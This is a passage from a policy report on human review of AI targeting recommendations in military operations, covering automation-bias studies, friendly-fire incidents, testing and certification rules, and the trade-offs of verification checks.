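A far shorter review time was reported in Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published interviews with six anonymous intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that marked people as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target. The officers said reviewers mainly checked that the person was a man, although they knew the system was wrong in about 10 percent of cases. That check would catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a male civilian.

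The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict who is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definitions. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, also consider the reports of reviews lasting seconds "likely incorrect". They cite a later Washington Post investigation and attribute how Israel used Lavender to the level of confidence its commanders would accept.

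The dispute is hard to settle from outside because the officers' accounts are anonymous and the military, in its reply, set out what analysts must do but not how long they took. The officer who described 20-second reviews also said he handled dozens of targets a day. Sixty reviews at that speed would take 20 minutes. If his account is right, the number of targets did not force him to be so quick, and a rule or a commander could have required longer reviews.

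### What experiments have found

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. A person may act on wrong advice, or fail to act because the machine raised no alert. The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice when it deserves trust.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested reliance on AI among 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in testing.

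People who knew least about AI changed their answers after about 20 percent of the AI's recommendations, compared with 25 percent for people with a moderate background in AI and 16 percent for those with the most. Changing an answer was often right, so these rates measure reliance more than error. Describing the AI as thoroughly tested raised the rate by less than two percentage points. This is discouraging for certification because it suggests that many people hardly adjust their trust when they learn how well a system has been tested.

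Future officers did better in the follow-up study. In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of all trials, and the civilians in 9 percent. Counting only the trials in which the advice was wrong, the adjusted estimates are about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for civilians. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was supposedly well tested.

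Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the difference, but acknowledge they cannot prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task. In untimed practice rounds they identified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly, compared with 52 percent for the civilians, who did little better than chance and so had good reason to take advice. The researchers adjusted for practice scores, but timing may also have played a role, because the civilians took the survey in 2022, before chatbots became common.

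Both groups seemed to reject correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, far more often than they accepted wrong advice. This figure is probably too high. The number of trials is close to what one would expect if the study included every easy round with AI advice, so some of these "rejections" may come from people whose first answer already agreed with the AI.

A targeting cell differs from the experiment in ways that could make automation bias worse. Participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice, whereas Maven can show an officer a box already drawn around the target. The advice in the experiment was wrong about half the time, so participants had reason to stay alert. According to a 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues cite, people make more automation-bias errors when the automation is consistently accurate. The experiment also could not measure what happens when a system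 raises no alert. Before the Minab strike, some Central Command staff reportedly trusted old records because the system had raised no alert.

People also tend to overlook things they rarely see. In a 2005 experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searched cluttered pictures for tools. They missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16 percent when one in ten did, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did. If reviewers of targets behaved the same way, they would miss 16 errors per 1,000 proposals from a system that was wrong 10 percent of the time, and 3 per 1,000 from a system that was wrong 1 percent of the time. The second system would still be much safer, but its reviewers would catch a smaller share of its mistakes.

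### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot air defence crews shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn describe simultaneous human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid and continued because units relied on automatic settings by default.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. The Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, so the crew thought they were under attack. Britain's Ministry of Defence concluded in 2004 that the software's criteria for such missiles were too broad. The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, was not working. The crew also could not see the wider air picture because their battery was still waiting for communications equipment from the United States. New Lines Magazine's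 *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) adds that the crew apparently had too little training.

The crew had about a minute to decide. They checked for a friendly signal, received none and fired. The British inquiry thought the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because its flight path was changing. But waiting would have been dangerous if the object had been a missile. The crew needed evidence that did not depend on the software's label or the aircraft's transponder, and the missing equipment might have supplied it.

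The second aircraft was a US Navy F/A-18, which a Patriot battery mistook for a ballistic missile. In *Army of None*, Paul Scharre recounts that radar interference had produced a false missile track. An officer told the crew to ready their launchers and meant to wait before firing, but the system was in automatic mode and fired without the officer's decision.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the operators had been "trained to trust the system's software". Such training makes sense under a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while the enemy fired only a handful of ballistic missiles, so nearly everything on the radar was friendly. With that many flights, the system was likely to misclassify at least one friendly aircraft, even if such errors were very rare.

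### The F-15s over Kuwait

On 2 March 2026, the third day of the war with Iran, three US F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) states that Kuwaiti air defences shot them down by mistake during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members survived.

The Wall Street Journal's sources said that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot had fired three missiles at the American jets, according to Zee News' *US-made Kuwaiti jet mistakenly shot down 3 US F-15s, finds preliminary probe*. Zougla's *Μαχητικό αεροσκάφος του Κουβέιτ κατέρριψε κατά λάθος τα τρία F-15 των ΗΠΑ*, a Greek report, notes that the Journal had three sources and that Reuters could not verify their account. New Lines Magazine wrote on 5 March that most people suspected a Patriot, a ground-based missile system. Investigators were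 also examining whether ground-based systems played a part, according to Up in the Sky's *Drie Amerikaanse F-15’s verloren door toedoen van één F-18* (2026).

If the Journal is right, the incident happened mainly because a person misidentified the aircraft, perhaps after communications or the electronic signals that identify friendly aircraft failed. It would then be weak evidence about automated air defence. The cause was still not public seven months later, when the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) listed the three jets as friendly-fire losses without explaining them.

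### The USS *Gettysburg*

The Navy has published a far better account of a similar mistake. In December 2024, after hours of defending against Houthi missiles and drones in the Red Sea, the cruiser *Gettysburg* fired two missiles at American F/A-18s returning to their carrier, hitting one and narrowly missing the other. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that a 152-page investigation found the incident entirely avoidable and attributed it to rushed training, failed equipment and repeated miscommunication.

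The ship's system for automatically tracking friendly aircraft was malfunctioning. The Washington Times reported that a new shift had taken over shortly before the shooting and did not know about the fault. A missing friendly marker on the display therefore looked like evidence of an enemy.

Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), another edition of Seck's report, reports that the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly tracks on what the crew had taken for a cruise missile, but by then it was too late. A voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." Word of a possible mistake spread over the next few minutes, but nobody gave an order.

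The investigators found that the captain's decision was "neither reasonable nor prudent" and that people at several levels could have prevented it, according to Task & Purpose. In a statement quoted by Janes, the Navy listed a "lack of forceful backup" on the cruiser among the causes. The many people aboard who could in principle have objected shared a faulty picture of the situation, had trained too little with the rest of the group, and did not challenge the captain firmly enough.

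### Why a second check may add little

If two reviewers each miss 5 percent of wrong targets and their misses are unrelated, only 0.25 percent of them will get past both (0.05 × 0.05). If the reviewers always miss the same ones, 5 percent will still get through and the second reviewer adds nothing. In a campaign with 13,000 proposed targets, 130 of them wrong, independent reviewers would probably let none through, while reviewers who always missed the same ones would let through six or seven.

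Most pairs of reviewers fall somewhere in between, because some errors are visible in the record and others are not. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 wrong targets, 40 have records that look perfect because the old description, the coordinates and the paperwork all agree. Anyone who relies on those records will approve all 40. Each reviewer also misses ten of the other 960 through haste or inattention.

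| Second reviewer | Wrong targets that get through |
|---|---:|
| None | 50 |
| Equally careful, using the same record | 40 |
| Uses a recent image and misses one error in five | 10 |
| Uses separate evidence and misses one error in twenty | 2 or 3 |

A second reviewer with a recent image is much less thorough here than the first, missing 20 percent of errors instead of 5. He still removes four times as many errors as a careful colleague who rereads the same record. Adding a third or fourth colleague with that record would still leave at least 40 errors.

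Reviewers can also miss the same error even when they work from different evidence. A reviewer who sees that a respected colleague has already approved a target may check it less carefully, and the colleague may have been less careful because he knew someone would check his work.

### Different evidence, and a question without the answer

The second reviewer should therefore start from different evidence, such as a recent image, an intercepted signal or a report from someone near the site. Asking "Do you agree that this is a barracks?" encourages the reviewer to say yes. It is better to show the reviewer an unlabelled image, ask what the building is, and only then reveal the official description. If the reviewer answers "a school, or perhaps a clinic" for a building listed as a barracks, someone must resolve the conflict.

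A review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that the best defences against automation bias make people engage critically with the output and verify it independently. Showing an explanation beside the recommendation can backfire if the explanation is too simple or too hard to follow, especially among people who know little about AI.

Comparing 1,000 targets with recent images would take 25 people a ten-hour day, at the 15 minutes per site assumed earlier. For a missile launcher that is about to leave, there may be no second source. The approving officer should at least know that, because two signatures on the screen would otherwise make it look as if there were more evidence than there is.

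### Planted errors

A force can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by giving them proposals it knows to be wrong. Airport security services similarly use software to insert images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. A targeting cell might plant a proposal that labels a school as military, relies on a record three years past its limit, or gives the coordinates of the building next door.

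If reviewers catch all of 60 planted errors, the rule of three gives 95 percent confidence that they miss fewer than 5 percent of errors of that kind. If one proposal in 100 contains a planted error, an officer who handles 80 proposals an hour needs 75 hours to see 60 planted errors, but ten officers together need about a working day. The cell should report the results by type of error, since people who spot every wrong coordinate may still overlook schools. Planting errors also makes them more common, which should help reviewers stay alert.

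Someone could strike a planted target, so exercises are the safest place for these tests. If a force runs them during operations, the software must block planted proposals from reaching any unit that can fire, and testers need to prove that the block works before they start. Reviewers may also learn to recognise the plants, so whoever creates them should copy the format and minor flaws of real records.

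### Workload limits and written reasons

A limit on approvals per hour protects time for review, but a uniform limit wastes some of that time on easy cases. An officer could spend one minute each on 20 sites that analysts observed last week and ten minutes each on four doubtful ones, and finish all 24 in an hour. Deciding which sites are doubtful is harder. If the cell had sorted targets by confidence, Minab would have passed as an easy case, because staff reportedly remained confident about the site's military label. The age of the last observation and the presence of civilian buildings nearby are safer criteria.

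Requiring a written reason can also usefully slow people down. A good reason cites the evidence, for example "image of 26 February shows trucks and armed guards at gate". Typing those 11 words takes roughly 15 seconds, a third of the time available at 80 targets an hour. If reasons become mandatory while the quota stays the same, officers will paste in stock phrases or let a language model write them. A certifier can look for this by counting identical reasons and checking a sample of reasons against the images they cite.

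### Training

The U.S. Army plans a standard eight-hour course for soldiers who will operate Maven. Its week of lessons for instructors ended on 27 February 2026, the day before the war with Iran began. Mike Clowser, who leads the training plan, said units were receiving Maven so quickly that the Army had to hurry to train them. The Army says the course will teach practical use and help commanders make more informed decisions faster, but its description doesn't mention teaching operators to recognise the system's mistakes.

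Eight hours of Maven training may be enough to learn the menus, but a short introduction could raise users' confidence before it improves their judgment. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people with some knowledge of AI relied on it more than people with very little, and only those with the most knowledge relied on it less. The experiment measured general experience with AI, so it suggests this risk but does not predict the effect of a Maven course.

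At the September hearing, Joseph Chapa, a scholar of military ethics and former officer, called for specialised training for people who work with targeting. He pointed out that statistical AI can fail differently from ordinary software, since a small change in the input may produce a very different output. Operators should see such failures in training, including cases where the system raises no alert.

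The *Gettysburg* investigation points to other gaps that a computer course cannot fill. Teams need to train together, with broken equipment and shift changes in the middle of an attack. An incoming officer should learn which sensors and checks are not working before doing anything else. Junior staff also need practice stopping a strike over a superior's objection, and commanders need practice accepting that decision when the alarm turns out to be false.

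### People make mistakes without AI too

People would still make these errors without the software. The West Point cadets misidentified 23 percent of the aircraft during practice, when they had no time limit and no AI. In Horowitz and Kahn's study, an algorithm's correction could help people who had little confidence in their own ability and first gave a wrong answer. Accuracy in this group rose from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent as background in AI increased.

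People can also override a machine that is right. In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and that the crew rejected the identification. The Navy's inquiry made the narrower finding that Aegis had recorded the aircraft climbing, as an airliner would, while crew members under stress reported that it was descending towards them. In either account, more trust in Aegis could have saved the people on board.

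Software may well help people make fewer mistakes in tasks such as spotting pedestrians in drone video. It can also take over dull work and leave officers more time for difficult cases, which is the best argument for using it in review.

That benefit depends on how a command uses the time. The officer in Bloomberg's account used all of it to approve 50 more targets an hour. If he had stayed at 30, at 45 seconds each, he would have finished in 22.5 minutes. The remaining 37.5 minutes would have given him more than 18 minutes for each of two doubtful targets, enough to study a new image, read the report behind the label and call the analyst.

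## Who must approve these systems, and what do the rules demand?

The Pentagon's main rule on AI in combat covers weapons but not software that recommends a target to an officer, even if the officer has only 45 seconds to decide. Other rules cover parts of that software, and the law of armed conflict applies to every attack, however the attacker found the target.

| Rule | Where it comes from | Weapon that selects its own targets | Software that recommends targets |
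|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to verify a target | Custom, and a treaty the US has not ratified | Applies | Applies |
| Directive 3000.09 | Pentagon policy | Applies | Does not apply |
| Legal review before purchase | Pentagon policy | Applies | No clear requirement |
| Operational test before full production | Statute | Applies to major programmes | Depends on how the Pentagon buys it |
| DoDM 5000.101, on testing AI | Pentagon policy | Applies if the test office oversees the programme | Applies if the test office oversees the programme |
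| Authorisation to operate | Statute and Pentagon policy | Applies to its software | Applies |

### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in 2012 and last revised it in January 2023. It covers autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets an operator has selected. Both must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Liang (2026) writes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that this phrase has lacked a clear definition.

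Suppose a company offers a drone that searches an area and attacks any missile launcher it finds. Under the directive, senior officials must review the drone before formal development and again before troops receive it. The company and the military must test it in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and test it again after changes to its software. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review if the need is urgent.

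Now suppose the company puts the same detector into Maven, where it draws a box around a vehicle and an officer orders the strike. The directive requires no senior review because it excludes systems that are not weapons, even though the detector will confuse the same lorries with launchers. Rosen and Anderson-Samways conclude that the directive does not cover decision support, and they blame the assumption that such software leaves human judgment intact because it does not fire anything. Someone could still argue for a wider reading, since the directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapons that use autonomy to identify targets and point them out to operators.

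The Pentagon may soon replace the directive, because a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, ordered a rewrite. In September, Oliverio still described the 2023 text as the current requirement.

### Operational testing

In 1983 Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, so that someone other than a weapon's developers would judge whether it worked. In an operational test, ordinary military users try a system in realistic conditions. By law, a major weapons programme cannot go into full production until it has completed this testing. The director reports to both Congress and the defence secretary.

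DoDM 5000.101, a Pentagon manual from December 2024, sets out how to plan tests for systems that contain AI or act autonomously, including decision-support systems. A test of Maven along these lines would have targeting staff work through a realistic strike list at wartime speed while testers counted the wrong targets that got through. That would measure how the software and its users perform together, which a detector's accuracy score cannot do.

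However, the manual matters most for programmes that the test office oversees, and software can avoid the heaviest oversight. Congress created a separate route for buying software in the defence act for 2020, and a programme on that route doesn't automatically count as a major programme, whatever it costs. In March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made it the preferred route for software. The legal link to production also suits missiles better than software platforms. A factory builds missiles in batches, but Maven gained 50,000 users in 2026 without a production line. Maven's status as a programme of record secures its budget but doesn't determine which tests it must pass.

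The test office has also shrunk. On 28 May 2025 Hegseth ordered its staff cut from 94 to 46, which the Pentagon said would save more than $300 million a year. Forty-eight salaries are a small fraction of that, so most of the saving must come from work the office paid others to do. Liang reports that the 2027 budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

The Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps have their own operational test organisations, so halving the Pentagon office's staff does not halve the testing. The office mainly approves the services' plans, watches their tests and reports on the results. But the services also want the systems they are testing, so the cut falls on the people with the least reason to overlook a bad result.

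### The board that can waive requirements

The January 2026 AI strategy created a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive non-statutory requirements (those the Pentagon imposed on itself) in testing, contracting and hiring. The board cannot set aside the law that requires operational tests of major programmes, but it could in principle waive a testing requirement in DoDM 5000.101, a Pentagon manual. Outsiders would need a list of the board's waivers, with reasons, to know how often it waives testing requirements for software used in targeting.

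Kane and Chaudhry note that the strategy set a 30-day deadline for adopting new models but postponed guidance on how to meet it. On 1 May the Pentagon raised the number of AI companies cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in evaluation facilities, staff or legal capacity.

If each of the eight released three models a year, testers would receive 24, or one about every 15 days. A team that needed the full 30 days for each model would always have to run two evaluations at once. It would actually have less than 30 days for testing, because that period also has to cover security approval and installation. A force could reduce the load by refusing updates that don't help with a particular task, but a deadline for adoption discourages that.

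Hegseth also told the department on 9 January to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Once a contract contains that term, the supplier's own restrictions no longer limit how a command uses the model in targeting. The remaining limits are the law and whatever policies the Pentagon keeps.

### What Congress has required so far

The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, deals with AI models more directly than Directive 3000.09 does. According to the research institute LawAI, the act requires a standard framework for assessing the models the Pentagon already uses, along with guidelines for buying future ones. Section 1533 assigns the assessment to a team from several offices. The framework did not yet exist when Rosen and Anderson-Samways wrote their memo, and they asked for more money for testing in the meantime. The act also set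 up a committee of senior officials to write policy on more advanced AI.

Other sections protect existing oversight. Section 1061 increases congressional scrutiny of autonomous weapons, according to Lawfare. Section 1507 protects the red teams that support operational tests by attacking systems to find their weaknesses. It appears in the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

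A framework for assessing models would help evaluate the language model in Maven. It would not necessarily cover the age of the records the model uses, or whether an officer has time to question its answer.

The bills for fiscal 2027 address targeting more directly. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* describes a House provision that would extend the Pentagon's guidelines to AI that would "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force. The provision names target development and weaponeering (matching weapons to targets), so it would clearly cover Maven. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called this a "big change". He argued that a conventional planning staff has built-in checks because its members have different expertise, while it is almost impossible to follow how an AI reaches a recommendation.

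The Senate committee's draft is more detailed. It would require the systems it covers to have human supervision, a way to stop them, manual control if they fail, and records of the data and logic behind target selection. It would also write the directive's review process into law and create a repository of failures and near misses. The false report about the Chinese ship would clearly belong there. The Pentagon would also have to study whether AI erodes its users' skills, which matters if a small targeting cell has to work without its software.

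Liang writes that the House bill is less detailed and leaves more to the Pentagon. A law that combined the House bill's scope with the Senate draft's detail would close much of the gap in Directive 3000.09, but it would still need people to carry it out. The Senate draft would make the operational test office responsible for ensuring that systems work against enemies that adapt, despite the proposed cut to the office's budget.

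Neither version was law in early December 2026. The House passed its bill 216 to 212 on 22 July (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). Most Democrats voted against it because of the war with Iran. The Senate's version failed to reach the floor on a 50 to 46 vote, according to the watchdog group POGO. Senator Tim Kaine expected the act and the defence spending bill to "get resolved at the same time" (Defense Daily, *Kaine*).

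On 3 December the Senate majority leader, John Thune, began the procedure for a vote on a package that might include the act (Richman, 2026, *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*). Government funding was due to run out on 11 December. The main dispute was still whether to cut off money for the war, so the AI provisions could pass or fail for reasons unrelated to AI.

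### The duty to verify a target

The clearest statement of this duty is in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 57 requires people who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is not civilian. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. If there is doubt about whether a normally civilian building is in military use, Article 52 requires the attacker to presume that it is not. The treaty lists schools as an example of such buildings. Article 50 has a similar presumption for people.

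The United States and Iran signed the protocol but never ratified it, so it did not govern the Minab strike. The Geneva Conventions of 1949 and the Hague Regulations of 1907 bind the United States, but they do not state the duty to verify in these terms. That duty applies to US forces mainly as customary law, which arises from what states consistently do because they believe the law requires it. The International Committee of the Red Cross listed verification as a rule in its 2005 study of customary law. The United States disputed the study's methods but accepts that attackers must take feasible precautions to protect civilians. A UN mission could therefore fault the United States over Minab under the duty to verify, even though that duty is best known from the protocol.

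The presumption is less settled as customary law. The Pentagon used to deny in its *Law of War Manual* that customary law included it. Under the July 2023 edition, commanders are to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones, so the law sets no minimum time for checking a target. If a missile launcher is about to leave, a quick comparison of data from two sensors may be all that is feasible. Much more checking is feasible for a building that will still be there tomorrow, and a commander who strikes it today needs a military reason for skipping the extra checks. A quota of 80 approvals an hour is a weak reason, because the command sets the quota.

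AI can also make more checks feasible. If software can compare 1,000 sites with public maps in a few minutes, a force that has the software will find it hard to argue that the comparison was impractical. A faster chain may therefore raise the legal standard for the force that uses it.

The presumption offers limited protection because it applies only when there is doubt. An outdated record that appears reliable, like the one in Minab, can prevent the doubt that would have protected the school. The duty to verify therefore has to be met first, and an alert that a record needs checking is a good reason to doubt it.

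The law also does not specify how much doubt is needed before a person must be presumed a civilian. When Britain ratified Additional Protocol I in 1998, it declared that this presumption applies only where substantial doubt remains after an assessment of the information reasonably available. No treaty sets a percentage that engineers could use as a detector's threshold.

### Legal review of new weapons

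Article 36 of the same protocol requires states to determine whether a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" would break the law in some or all circumstances. The United States is not bound by it, but its own policy is to review weapons before buying them. Directive 3000.09 repeats this review requirement for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

Whether a target recommender needs such a review is disputed. Maps, radios and binoculars also inform attacks, and lawyers do not review each new model as a weapon. But a recommender can determine which sites an officer considers at all. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want mandatory legal reviews that treat decision-support systems as a means or method of warfare.

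A traditional review would be of limited use here. Reviewers check whether a weapon is unlawful by nature, for example because nobody can aim it, and almost any recommender could pass because careful staff could use it lawfully. A better approach would be to test whether staff can still meet their duty to verify when they use the software at the planned pace. The result could change with each new model, so a single review at purchase would soon be out of date.

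Recent US policy is making some reviews faster and narrower. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that a September 2026 memo on defences against drones calls for weapon reviews within ten days of receiving the necessary information. Systems that are not weapons, such as passive sensors, will not face extensive review. Directive 3000.09 makes the same distinction between weapons and other systems. But systems that cannot fire can still influence decisions to fire, as in 2003, when Patriot crews fired because of what their software showed them.

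### Britain and NATO

In November 2024 Britain's Ministry of Defence published the first part of Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, an internal rulebook. It applies to AI across the ministry and the armed forces, so it covers a program that recommends targets even if that program controls no weapon. Teams must assess ethical risks throughout a system's life. Each of the ministry's main organisations must appoint a senior officer responsible for AI, and riskier projects need approval at a higher level.

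This policy covers the software that the US directive leaves out, but the ministry still applies it to itself, and the responsible officer works for the organisation that wants the system. Britain has a stronger model in military aviation, which has a separate regulator, but no equivalent exists for military AI. After a Nimrod patrol aircraft exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people, an inquiry severely criticised the aircraft's safety case, and the government created the Military Aviation Authority to regulate airworthiness.

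NATO's members agreed on six principles for responsible use of AI in 2021, including reliability, traceability and the ability to disengage a system that behaves in unintended ways. The alliance then set up a board of national experts to put the principles into practice. The board began work on a certification standard for responsible AI in 2023, but member states remain in charge of their own forces and weapons.

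NATO acquired its version of Maven in March 2025, six months after setting out its requirements, and called the purchase one of the quickest in its history. Officers from many countries may work on the platform under different legal obligations. Every NATO member except the United States and Türkiye is party to Additional Protocol I. A British officer therefore has a treaty duty to verify a target, while an American officer has a similar duty under customary international law.

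### Did the old requirements block useful systems?

There is good evidence that some approval requirements caused delay without adding protection. Chasing missing forms and duplicating reviews make nobody safer, and Carroll's study of software approvals found that much of the delay came before testing began. Kane and Chaudhry criticise the Pentagon's current course but say the barriers it removed were long overdue for removal. Retired Lieutenant General Bill Bender told Air & Space Forces Magazine that AI in target planning "begs for legislative oversight, at a minimum", but he also worried that officials would be slow to loosen controls as the technology improved.

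The most practical argument for speed is in the memo on drone defences, since a base under attack cannot wait months for permission to use a radio frequency. Under the memo, commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system, services must accept each other's test results, and any refusal needs a signed explanation. ExecutiveGov lists no matching duty to explain an approval. If approving is easier than refusing, a tired official will tend to approve. An interim approval still requires tests that point to low or manageable risk. The urgency that justifies this speed, as in automated air defence, is usually missing when software proposes buildings to bomb.

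*The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), a report for the Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University, criticizes the Pentagon for having "sharply curtailed" its efforts to test major weapons and assess risks to civilians as use of AI grew. Toh and Ayoub also ask whether the Pentagon can get enough data from its suppliers to evaluate proprietary systems at all. A tester who is only allowed to query a model and read its answers cannot examine its training data. They add that companies with a financial stake in the technology have gained influence over how the government buys, tests and oversees it.

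Kane and Chaudhry see the same imbalance in the June presidential memorandum. It makes assurance, the work of ensuring that AI is reliable and controllable, one of its four pillars, but it names no office to do this work and directs no money to it. Yet it sets a one-month deadline for adopting models. They argue that this imbalance will eventually slow adoption, because troops stop using tools when nobody has identified how they fail.

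Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose naming one accountable person for each strike that involves AI-generated targets or recommendations, and having people carefully review every such target at each stage of the targeting cycle. At 1,000 targets a day, a ten-minute review at only two stages would take 333 hours, or 33 people working ten hours each. A large command could staff this, but it would use up some of the labour the software saved. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also want systems to keep readable records of their reasoning. Such records help an investigator only if they reflect how the software reached its answer, and Oliverio reports Joseph Chapa's warning that complex systems make this hard to reconstruct afterwards.

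Hegseth's 2025 order defended the cuts to the test office by describing the functions he removed as redundant or not required by law. The Pentagon's January strategy argues that moving too slowly is a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning a model that does not fully behave as its users intend. Both points could be right for a program that sorts supply requests. For targeting, the Pentagon would have to show who now does the test office's necessary work, and it has published little that would let anyone check. The critics have the better case on this question, but their evidence concerns staff, budgets and missing responsibilities, and does not establish how many more errors have resulted.

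### The part nobody has to certify

Many parts of a strike already have an authority responsible for them. Military engineers certify that the aircraft is fit to fly, safety boards examine the munition, and an authorising official accepts the security risk of the network. A certified analyst measures the aimpoint. The geospatial agency can accredit a vision model if its supplier applies.

No published US rule requires any organization to certify that the steps between the stored record and the officer's approval work as a whole. Such a certification would need to establish that the records are current enough, that warnings about old records reach the screen, that the software's recommendations are reliable in the conditions of the day, and that reviewers catch errors at the pace the command has set. Target vetting covers part of this for individual targets, but it is optional.

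In Minab, the Defense Intelligence Agency, Palantir and Central Command each had a defined job, but nobody had to test what would happen when an outdated record passed through all three.

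## Which checks should hold a strike, and what should a certificate say?

A check can stop a wrong strike, but a real target may escape while staff carry out the check. Let *p* be the chance that the target is wrong, *c* the share of such errors that the check catches, *H* the harm of a wrong strike, *V* the value of a right one, and *L* the chance that a real target escapes during the check. If a wrongly identified site does not move and the check rejects no valid target, the check is worth doing when the average harm it prevents, *c* · *p* · *H*, exceeds the average value it loses, *L* · (1 − *p*) · *V*.

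### When a check is worth the delay

Suppose a check catches 80 percent of errors (*c* = 0.8), and a wrong strike does 20 times as much harm as a right one does good (*H* = 20*V*). A barracks will still be there tomorrow, so *L* is close to zero and the check is worth doing even if very few targets are wrong.

Missile launchers are harder to check in time because they move. If they stay in one place for 20 minutes on average and are equally likely to leave at any moment, the chance that one leaves within *t* minutes is 1 − e^(−*t*/20), so 39 percent would leave during a ten-minute check.

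| Chance that the target is wrong | Harm the check prevents | Value it loses | Does it pay? |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| 5 percent | 0.80*V* | 0.37*V* | Yes |
| 1 percent | 0.16*V* | 0.39*V* | No |

The two sides are equal when about 2.4 percent of targets are wrong.

At 5 percent, striking without the check would be worse than not striking, because the force would gain 0.95*V* on average and do harm worth 1.00*V*. With the check, it would lose some launchers but still have a net gain of 0.38*V*.

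At 1 percent, a shorter check can still be worthwhile, because a one-minute look that catches only half the errors prevents harm of 0.10*V* and loses 0.05*V*. Staff should therefore start with the checks that catch the most errors per minute.

If a wrongly identified vehicle can also drive away, the ten-minute check prevents slightly more harm at 1 percent (0.18*V*), but still too little to justify the check. False rejections matter more. If a check on fixed sites permanently ruled out one valid target in five, it would lose 0.20*V* and no longer be worthwhile at 1 percent. But a fixed site that fails a check can be checked again, so most false rejections would only cause a delay.

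All these inputs are illustrative, and *H* and *V* are very hard to measure. There is no accepted way to compare the deaths of schoolchildren with the loss of a missile launcher, and a launcher that is about to fire may itself kill many people. A commander can avoid setting exact values by asking how large the harm of a wrong strike would have to be, relative to the benefit of a right one, to justify the ten-minute check. The harm would have to be about nine times the benefit if 5 percent of targets are wrong, and nearly 50 times if 1 percent are.

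The law also forbids a commander to skip a feasible check because its drawbacks outweigh its benefits in the model. The model is better suited to deciding which checks to do first and which to prepare in advance.

### Checks that add no delay

*L* depends only on the time a check adds. If an analyst confirmed last week that a building was a barracks, that check adds no time today.

One reason to check early is that misidentification led to about half of the civilian casualties US forces caused in Afghanistan, according to CNA (2018), a US defence research organisation. In one case, forces mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for men. CNA concludes that controls on the decision to fire are too narrow to protect civilians, and recommends a safety net that also covers targeting practice, policy and testing.

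Other checks can run while the strike is being prepared. In the earlier launcher example, the aircraft needed 20 minutes to reach the road. An analyst could spend ten of them studying new video, and the crew would release the weapon only after a second confirmation. The crew must treat silence as a refusal, because if their orders were to continue unless told to stop, a lost radio link would have the same effect as an approval.

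CNA's *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* proposes software that watches the area around a target and sends an alert if more people appear. This check can run until the weapon can no longer be recalled, and it catches a danger that no earlier review could have found.

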